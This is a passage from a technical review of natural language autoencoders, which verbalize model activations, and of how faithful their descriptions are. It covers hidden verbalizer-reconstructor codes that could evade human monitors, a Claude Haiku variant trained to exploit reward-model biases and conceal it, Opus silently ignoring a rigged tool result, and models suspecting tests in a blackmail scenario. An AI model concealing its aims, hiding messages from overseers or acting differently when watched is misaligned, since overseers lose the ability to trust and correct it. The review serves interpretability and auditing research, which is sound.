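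The amount of noise matters. With hardly any, the reconstructor can see the activation and doesn't need the description. In an early test with almost no noise, the errors for right and wrong descriptions differed by only 0.003, compared with 0.625 when the input was almost all noise. With nothing but noise, however, the task turns back into ordinary reconstruction. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

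R = −½ ∫ (average squared error in predicting the noise) dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and it ranges from −8 to 8. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" earns about 0.69 more on average than an uninformative description. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the information gained by halving the possibilities.

The team trained a standard NLA and a Flow-NLA for each of three models. A judge who sees only the description predicts the text's properties, its continuation, and whether the target answers, refuses or asks for clarification. Usefulness in the table is the average of the scores for these three predictions.

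| Target | Unsupported claims, Anthropic's release | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Usefulness, standard NLA | Usefulness, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% | 82.4 | 81.1 |

In all three models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with standard training, with almost no loss of usefulness. It mostly prevented the increase that occurs in standard training, so a clear majority of claims were still unsupported.

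The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. It shows that the standard reward ignores some true information, but not why it would favour false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can also favour unsupported wording, and say its effect on confabulation has to be tested by experiment. Guessing a specific name may earn a verbalizer less extra reward when correct but incomplete information is also rewarded. Some of the improvement may also come from other changes, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors instead of the latest one.

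### Paying for true claims

A more direct repair is to have a judge reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had already completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the activation's position, four continuations of it that the program had sampled, and a shuffled group of descriptions. It gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the program added

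0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. The largest possible bonus or penalty is thus only 0.0213, but descriptions of the same activation usually have similar reconstruction errors, so the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in reward.

After 50 such steps, the verbalizer's claims about the text were substantially more accurate. It became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers injected into the activations, but it did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests. Opus 4.8 also judged the accuracy test, although with a different prompt, so some of the gain could come from the verbalizer learning to make claims that Opus 4.8 rates as accurate.

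When the team rewarded accuracy throughout training, false claims decreased mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. One test text advertises an event that honours students of Korean and gives its winners Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training was correct but much less informative, describing an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture, in a "likely university setting".

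The judge's instructions were supposed to prevent vagueness by giving vague statements almost no reward. But the judge also penalized mistakes heavily. Suppose that a correct detail earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a vague phrase earns 0. If guesses at details are right 24% of the time, as in Anthropic's measurements, each guess loses 0.52 points on average, so the verbalizer does better by staying vague. Some of that vagueness is appropriate, because if an activation doesn't contain the university's name, its description shouldn't name a university. But the verbalizer may also learn to leave out details that the activation does contain.

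Keeping the supervision short limited the damage. Vagueness, as Opus rated it, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 over the 50 steps. This doesn't show that 50 is the best number of steps, which developers would have to find for each model.

The judge compares descriptions with the text, so it can't reward true claims about the activation that go beyond the text. Under its instructions, it neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state. Lek and colleagues avoided this kind of supervision because it could steer descriptions away from information that only the activation contains. Using the judge makes a description's checkable claims more trustworthy, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the uncheckable ones have improved too.

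### Training the target model instead

Dingeto argues that developers should change the target model, since a verbalizer can't reliably report information that the activation doesn't clearly contain. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to one of the target's layers while the target is still training. Each classifier has to recover a chosen piece of information from the activation, such as whether a certain word has recently appeared. The target then minimizes

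language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. This training pushes the target to keep the chosen information in a form that a simple classifier can read. Dingeto then discards the classifiers and tests the model with newly fitted probes, in case the target and the classifiers have adapted to each other.

Dingeto first tried RECAP on small models trained on stories built from a template, so the truth about every activation is known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer reads an activation from before the story mentions her juggling or the bead she finds. With an ordinary target, the verbalizer placed Mia at a market with a mirror, but with a RECAP target it correctly reported the forest and the compass.

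Across the test stories, almost 100% of claims about the chosen information were true, and the target's language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001. But the verbalizer still made up later events, which the activation couldn't contain. For example, it claimed that Mia would find an acorn. Of its 800 claims about later events, 706 were false. RECAP gives a verbalizer more information to report, but doesn't train it to leave out details the activation can't contain.

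The gains were smaller with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training with classifiers for 64 common content words. A new verbalizer's claims that one of these words had appeared in the last 64 tokens were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary target. The claims covered 29% of the words that had appeared, up from 7%.

Probes did better than the verbalizer at reading the same activations. When a probe found as many of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of its answers were right, compared with 44% to 63% for various versions of the verbalizer. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. Dingeto therefore recommends using probes to check the verbalizer's claims. Given one true and one false claim, a probe on the RECAP model scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared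 with 82.3% on the ordinary model. The RECAP probe caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

This check also works on deliberate falsehoods. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, picking the false word that lowered the reconstruction score least. The score barely fell, but the probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance.

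The protection covers only the information developers choose in advance. For the next 64 most common words, which had no classifiers, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Covering 64 words had no clear downside, but covering 512 raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20. Most of the benefit also disappeared after 250 further training steps without the classifiers, although applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it.

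These limits make RECAP hard to apply to the questions auditors care about most. A classifier for "compass" can learn from the text, which either contains the word or doesn't, but a classifier for a hidden goal would need examples in which someone already knows the model's goal. Supervised question-answering has the same limitation. Dingeto also found that patching activations hardly changed the model's behaviour, even though information was easy to read from them. A claim that a probe confirms may therefore describe something the model stores but doesn't use.

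## Checking for hidden codes, copied text and outside inference

A verbalizer's explanation can pass a judge's check against the input text without describing the activation. The verbalizer could hide information in the wording of a true sentence, where only the reconstructor would detect it. It could quote the input, which is accurate but gives developers no new information. It could also infer a correct answer that the target model never computed. Researchers need other tests to catch these problems.

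### How two models can end up with a private language

The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which a speaker sees something and sends a signal, and a listener acts on that signal. Both win if the action fits what the speaker saw. Lewis argued that a signal means only what the two players settle on. A red flag can stand for a storm or for fair weather, as long as both players give it the same meaning.

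Researchers in emergent communication train neural networks to play such games. Networks that train together can settle on signals that work only between them. If they start with a human language and gradually move away from it as they are trained to increase a reward, researchers call the change language drift. Lee and colleagues studied it in 2019 and Lazaridou and colleagues in 2020, years before Anthropic published its NLAs.

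Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, analyses NLA training as a game of this kind, with the verbalizer as speaker and the reconstructor as listener. A short proof shows why reconstruction can't reveal a private language. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading. The rebuilt activation is then

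R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

so every reconstruction score stays the same. But a person reading the descriptions would now think the target expects a penalty when it expects a reward.

Reconstruction doesn't favour English over any of these alternatives, so the seeds and the KL penalty have to keep the descriptions in English. During the warm start, both models learn to use ordinary descriptions, so a code would probably have to develop gradually, through small choices of wording that the penalty hardly discourages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training would probably degenerate into hidden codes under enough optimization pressure, although they haven't seen this in their runs.

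### Rewording the descriptions

If the reconstructor relies only on a description's meaning, another model should be able to reword the description with little loss of FVE. Rewording should destroy any information that the reconstructor gets from particular words or from the order of the points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from different stages of training and shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. The French result is especially reassuring because translation replaces nearly every word. The team concluded there was little evidence of hidden codes.

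The large drops in FVE from summaries and coherence rewrites are harder to interpret. They may have grown late in training, as they would if the verbalizer were developing a code. But both kinds of rewriting delete content, so FVE should fall even if the verbalizer writes plain English.

If the lost information had been in the choice of words, paraphrasing would have removed it too, so it was more likely in the claims themselves. This doesn't rule out a code, because a false claim can act as a signal. For example, a paraphraser would preserve three wrong surnames that together hint at the right one, and the reconstructor could still use them.

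Denamganaï ran a similar test on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations. An outside model reworded each description without changing its claims. Damage was the angle by which rewording turned the rebuilt activation, divided by the angle by which substituting another conversation's description turned it. Damage is 0 if rewording leaves the activation's direction unchanged and 1 if it turns the activation as far as the substitution does.

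Denamganaï predicted substantial damage before running the experiment, but the median was only 0.021. The rebuilt activation also identified the right conversation out of 40 as often as before, 91.7% of the time.

There were some signs of a shared convention. Paraphrases did more damage than swapping in words the verbalizer had ranked highly, even when both changed the same amount of wording. The difference was 0.073 (p = 0.041), which is weak evidence. More worryingly, 5% of the paraphrases caused damage above 0.25 although a judge model had found their meaning unchanged, and a person couldn't identify these paraphrases by reading them.

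Putting a description's words in random order caused damage of 0.152, about seven times as much as paraphrasing. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any private convention is mostly about word order, but scrambling should make ordinary English harder for any reader too. It is more surprising that scrambling did so little damage. The reconstructor probably relies largely on which words are present, which would also explain why contradictions between sentences affect it so little.

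### Giving the descriptions to a different reader

Another way to look for a code is to use a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Denamganaï did this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of 96 conversations (93 for Gemma), a model wrote short true accounts of, for example, the topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A reconstructor turned the NLA's description and all the accounts into vectors and ranked the accounts by similarity to the description.

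A reader can sometimes spot the true account without any help, because the false ones are edited copies of it. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description of the wrong conversation and subtracted the result:

gain = (score with the right description − score with a wrong one) / (1 − score with a wrong one)

The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one. A gain of 0% means the description didn't help, and a gain of 100% means it led to a perfect ranking.

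On Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's own reconstructor, which had trained with the verbalizer, gained 17.8%, and Gemma's gained 18.1%. But on Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's, so Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor do seem to share conventions that Qwen's reconstructor hasn't learned. When Denamganaï replaced the descriptions with paraphrases, Qwen's reconstructor instead did 18 points better than Gemma's. Denamganaï has no explanation for this.

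The result for Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither reconstructor could do the task well. With paraphrased accounts, their gains fell to 2.0% and 7.3%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Two reconstructors that get almost no information from a text will score about the same whether or not it contains a code.

An easier task, in which the false accounts came from other conversations, gives better evidence. Gemma's reconstructor gained 63.6% from Qwen's descriptions, compared with 58.4% for Qwen's own reconstructor. Most of the information that identifies a conversation must therefore be available to another model.

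A hidden code also doesn't explain why the descriptions are so poor at separating true accounts from similar false ones. A language model that read the descriptions as ordinary English gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation instead, it gained between 92% and 100%. If the details were in a hidden code, the verbalizer's training partner should have been able to use them, but it did no better than the model reading the descriptions as English.

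Denamganaï also describes a test by Audrey Anurin, in which one model's reconstructor was given descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The descriptions remained usable, but the switch lowered FVE by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A sizeable part of that gain therefore depends on which verbalizer and reconstructor are paired. The pair could be using a hidden code, but two models may also associate the same English words with slightly different things.

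### Making a code useless

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used rewording only as a test. Developers could also put a paraphraser between the verbalizer and the reconstructor during training, so the reconstructor never receives the verbalizer's exact words. Information hidden in the wording would then earn no reward. Several paraphrasers from unrelated model families would be safer than one, because a paraphraser copied from the target might preserve the target's subtle habits of wording. Paraphrasing would add a model call for every description, or about a million calls for a run the size of Bazzani and Mossing's.

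Paraphrasing can't remove a code carried by a description's claims rather than its wording. If the verbalizer always writes "Portuguese" when the text is about Latin America, a good paraphraser will keep "Portuguese". Alignment Research Center's warning about made-up answers to uncheckable questions also applies here. Using paraphrases in training makes them less useful as a test, since a verbalizer that has learned to get a code past one paraphraser will pass a test that uses the same one. Developers would need to reserve another method, such as translation, for testing.

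A second option is to score descriptions with a frozen reconstructor, which can't learn a new convention alongside the verbalizer. Laban and colleagues froze their scoring models for this reason. But a frozen reconstructor also can't learn to use better descriptions, and the verbalizer may find wording that happens to score well with that particular model. Mistral's descriptions of the dead Chihuahua, for example, came from training against a frozen model. Rotating among several reconstructors would reduce the reward for such wording, because it would have to work with all of them.

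Denamganaï points to off-belief learning, a related method from emergent communication. It trains agents to use only signals with a grounded meaning, so that they can cooperate with partners they have never met. A person reading an NLA's descriptions is like one of these unfamiliar partners, but NLA training doesn't prepare the verbalizer for them.

### Copying the input

A verbalizer could also earn a high reward by writing out the input, as Chalnev warned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their verbalizers can't copy everything, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts. They suggest that within that limit, describing some of the target's processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting the text.

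The limit is less protective than this suggests, because the verbalizer doesn't need to copy everything. In Zhang and Turner's quoting run, the last 64 tokens were enough for good reconstruction, and 500 tokens is more than seven times that length. The obstacle was recovering those tokens from the activation.

How well a model can recover the input depends partly on how many activations it receives. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations it produced. The reconstructions were very close to the original when the models received the activations from every token, but much less accurate when they received only one. An NLA's verbalizer reads one activation at a time, which probably restricts copying more than the length limit does, though a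 more capable verbalizer might recover more of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input word for word, but that this copying doesn't dominate. Other quotations are invented. Descriptions for the rabbit couplet referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which isn't in the prompt. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that the released open-model NLAs mostly act as summarizers, and attributed much of their reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt".

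Summarizing the text raises the same problem as copying it, because anyone with the text could write a summary. Counting matching phrases would catch quotations but not summaries. A better test would have an outside model summarize the text without seeing the activation, then give that summary to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor did better with the verbalizer's description than with the best such summary, that would be evidence that the verbalizer reads something more from the activation. The reconstructor would first need some training on the outside model's summaries, since otherwise it might do badly only because their style was unfamiliar.

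### Working out the answer

Chalnev imagines a target that is partway through 4 × 7 + 5, and a researcher who wants to know whether it has computed 28 yet. The verbalizer might recover the problem from the activation and do the multiplication itself. It would then write "28" whether or not the target had got that far, and checking that 28 is correct wouldn't show which model had computed it. Chalnev's own verbalizer was too bad at arithmetic for this to be much of a risk, but a copy of a frontier model could easily do it.

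A similar case came up during Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result.

A verbalizer that could solve the problem itself might have produced the same descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different SAE features contribute to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 fired while Opus was reading the problem, before the tool had returned anything, and influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did. The descriptions were right in this case, but confirming them required a separate method that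 lacks a language model's ability to do sums.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider inference by the verbalizer the most worrying way a description could be unfaithful. They speculate that inference is less of a problem with the verbalizer than with a target answering a follow-up question, because the target can combine clues from the whole transcript, while the verbalizer has only one activation. This is plausible for conclusions that depend on many scattered clues, but less reassuring for a short sum, which may fit into a single activation.

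### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer can also add facts that it learned in its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with two methods older than NLAs. One, a reader trained on LatentQA, received the activations from every token. The other, Patchscopes, inserts one activation into a model that hasn't been trained to read activations and has it complete a prompt.

They began with questions that other researchers had used to evaluate these methods, such as which currency a country uses. They also gave the questions and the input text, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA reader and the ordinary model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary model did better than both. A high score on these questions therefore isn't evidence that a method reads anything from the target model beyond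 its input.

The team then trained targets on biographies of invented people, so that the target knew things the verbalizer didn't. There were three versions:

| Version | Example of what the target learns | LatentQA reader's accuracy on country of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | Someone with an Italian name comes from Italy | 72% |
| Details shuffled | The same person comes from Japan | 3% |
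| Names and details all made up | An invented name belongs to an invented country | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could infer the country from the name. In the fully invented version, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of detail, such as favourite food and favourite sport. When the target had learned the shuffled details, the verbalizer's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones.

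In the most direct test, the team taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target, then gave the verbalizer the target's activations. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the LatentQA reader scored between 12% and 45% and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. On average, they did about as well as when the target had learned the facts too (27% against 24% for the LatentQA reader, and 37% against 35% for Patchscopes). Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because each kind of detail in the enlarged dataset had at most ten possible answers. But the target's knowledge made no apparent difference to the scores.

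Better training seems to help. The Activation Oracles correctly answered some questions about shuffled biographies, so they evidently got some of the target's knowledge from its activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters and didn't test NLAs.

An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so it normally knows what the target knows. This avoids mistakes caused by differences in what the two models know, but makes it hard to tell where a fact in a description came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models. The descriptions sometimes named the study, even for general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" The NLA's training text never mentioned the study, but the verbalizer knew about it because it started as a copy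 of the target.

A comparison between layers suggests that the descriptions depended on the activations. The NLA that produced them read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular biases the model had learned. If the verbalizer had only been repeating information stored in its weights, the choice of layer shouldn't have made such a difference. Earlier research had also found features for flaws in reward models near the middle of the network but not in the later layers.

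### Keeping the text from giving the answer away

The cleanest control keeps the text the same and changes the target's internal state. A verbalizer that only reconstructs and interprets the text should then give the same description with and without the change. Denamganaï suggests steering the target's activations while it processes an unchanged transcript. Researchers would need to check separately that the steering changed the target's state as intended, and that the steered activations weren't too unusual for the verbalizer to interpret.

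Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the activation, it is probably reading that answer from the target.

Denamganaï tested whether a hint had changed the target model's answer, which can't be determined from the text alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Some prompts included a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If the model chose D only when it saw the hint, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the model had already chosen the hinted answer without seeing the hint. The two kinds of transcript look alike because the model gives the hinted answer in both.

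Even on this test, a reader can score well without any information about what happened inside the model. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while those in the control cases often pointed to the right one. A reader with knowledge of the correct answers can therefore say that the hint changed the model's answer whenever that answer is wrong. On one set of questions, this rule would be right 82% of the time for Qwen. Denamganaï removed this advantage in an additional score that used only cases with wrong hints and gave equal weight to control cases and cases in which the hint changed the answer.

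After this correction, no reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%. Just before the answer, none of Qwen's 465 descriptions or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. But the activations did contain relevant information that the verbalizers left out, and a linear probe, a much simpler method, could find it. On questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where knowing the right answers couldn't help, the probe separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. That score is probably somewhat too high, because Denamganaï had picked the best of nine token positions.

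## Testing what the descriptions are good for, and when to stop training

A simple probe beat written descriptions in Denamganaï's hint test, and also in an earlier comparison by Chalnev that used much easier questions, such as whether a text is about sport.

### Descriptions against probes

For each question, Chalnev trained a linear probe on labelled activations from Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 answered the same question from the verbalizer's description and the weight the reconstructor gave each word. Chalnev tried this with the activation at a text's last token and with the average activation over all its tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

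| Question | Probe, last token | Description, last token | Probe, average | Description, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
| Sport or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
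| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |

The probe scored higher than the descriptions in every comparison. The descriptions did little better than chance at identifying the language, probably because the verbalizer was trained only on English. A version trained on several languages scored 78.5% and 85.5%. On singular and plural, averaging lowered the descriptions' score by 25 points but did not lower the probe's, so the descriptions left out information that the averaged activation still contained.

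This comparison favours probes because each probe was trained on labelled examples of the one question it had to answer, whereas the verbalizer wrote its description without access to the question. Chalnev advises training a probe whenever you know in advance what you want to ask. Descriptions are more useful when nobody knows what to ask, or when there are no labelled examples.

In an arithmetic test, Qwen3-8B read expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and the verbalizer described the activation at the final space. For two-digit answers, a probe got the first digit right every time, while the descriptions contained that digit 52% of the time and never gave the whole answer. The verbalizer mostly wrote 5, 10, 12 or 15 whatever the expression was, so it probably got some first digits right only because the answer happened to begin with 1.

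### Finding a hidden aim

Auditors often start without a precise question, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in an auditing game, in which an auditor has to discover an aim that researchers have trained into a model. They used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's examples of the resulting habits include putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

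The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know the paper that introduced the game. They varied which tools it had, and these included conversation with the target, the NLA, an SAE and a search of the target's training data. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the target's odd habits. Its report had to establish that the target knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

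Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two researchers had tuned its instructions on 22 reports that they graded by hand. They had also added a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals, which an older version undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that read activations.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
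| None | The auditor sometimes found the aim | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, which included the Oxford documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |

According to the website Live in the Future, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. These figures are presumably for runs without training data. If runs were independent, ten runs with NLAs would have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success, but the developers would still have to recognize which report was right.

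In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. It failed partly because it was trained only on generic text, while the NLA had inherited the target's knowledge of the Oxford study. In earlier research, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents.

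An NLA would inherit its target's knowledge in a real audit too. But the documents also gave the target a ready-made phrase for its aim. A model that learned a bad aim from rewards alone might have no such phrase that the verbalizer could find.

The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect odd habits to their causes. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. The auditor did better with only the first stage of training data than with all of it. It seems to have assumed that the bad behaviour came from later training, so when it had that data, it searched there and missed the Oxford documents.

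### Detecting unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to replace it. It does not blackmail him or mention a test, but one description reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can check the descriptions against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they described 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test.

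- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Of 50 real coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The team added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested. Awareness in the descriptions rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations they tried.
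- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Awareness stayed the same or fell in all of them, though several of the differences were within noise.

Each result has another possible explanation. The verbalizer might itself recognize text that looks like a test, which would explain the effects of real transcripts and realistic prompts. In the steering experiment, it might just describe the direction that the team added. But neither explanation covers all three results, so the results together are fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something about the model's suspicion.

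The team doesn't claim the percentages are calibrated. The percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. In the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The percentages can therefore be used to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

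### Reading the transcript instead

NLAs also helped researchers diagnose a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied in it, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

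However, the NLA may not have been necessary. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four case studies from Anthropic's paper, including this one. (Adam Karvonen also led the work on Activation Oracles.) In each case, Opus could guess the cause the NLA had suggested when given only a description of the behaviour. The NLA could still have helped the researchers choose among several guesses, but the case studies don't measure this.

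To measure it, Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

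The team then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Opus could also call an NLA, an Activation Oracle or an SAE up to five times. Each NLA call described up to 32 tokens.

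None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone, for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no gain.

The tools did affect the predictions. In the randomNum case, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus find the cause. But other descriptions left out the relevant information or misled Opus. Descriptions usually mentioned the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but both were already visible in the transcript. They explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

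This helps explain why NLAs did better in the auditing game, where an auditor could look for content that didn't belong in the conversation, such as a reference to reward models in a chocolate recipe. With ordinary mistakes, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters.

CHIVE is only a stand-in for real audits, since anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly. Its behaviours are also simpler than those in Anthropic's safety reports, where auditors often want to know what a model believed. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about a model's beliefs often imply claims about causes. For example, learning that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if it wouldn't have bypassed the check without thinking so. It seems right, as they recommend, to treat causal claims from these tools as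 suggestive and to state separately what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

### Following a calculation

If descriptions could reveal a model's intermediate steps, developers could monitor reasoning that the model never writes down. Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt tested this in 2026 on about 900 school math competition problems. Three models with released NLAs had to answer without writing out any working, and each model's NLA described its activation at the last token before the answer.

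The table covers the easiest 123 problems. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 45 of them correctly. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, had much worse descriptions.

| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Makes clear which answer it will give | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
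| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions, for the slope of a line through two points, included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But the verbalizer could have worked these out itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten allowed reconstruction as accurate as the real description did.

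Small differences between problems were even harder to detect. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price of a can of soup in one problem and compared the resulting activations. For all three models, the set's average activation was closer to the actual activations than the NLA's reconstructions were, so the FVE within the set was below zero. Gemma's NLA did respond to the price, but Qwen's apparently didn't.

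Steering experiments need a control, as a test on wrong answers shows. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. Editing this mistake out of the description and steering Gemma with the difference led it to answer 6. But across 65 such problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, while steering with an edit from another random problem corrected 10, so almost any edit seems to have worked about equally well.

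The NLAs may be only partly responsible, because Gemma may not yet have computed an answer at the layer its NLA reads. In a preliminary test, probes at that layer predicted the answer's first token no better than always guessing "1".

### Answering questions, comparing models and saving money

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four stages of NLA training to answer questions, using LatentQA's data. All of them did better than Opus trained on the questions alone. But more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and the verbalizer from the warm start sometimes beat later ones. Starting with PastLens instead often worked just as well and took less compute. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by about 10%. The reinforcement learning is probably unnecessary for anyone who mainly wants a question-answering model.

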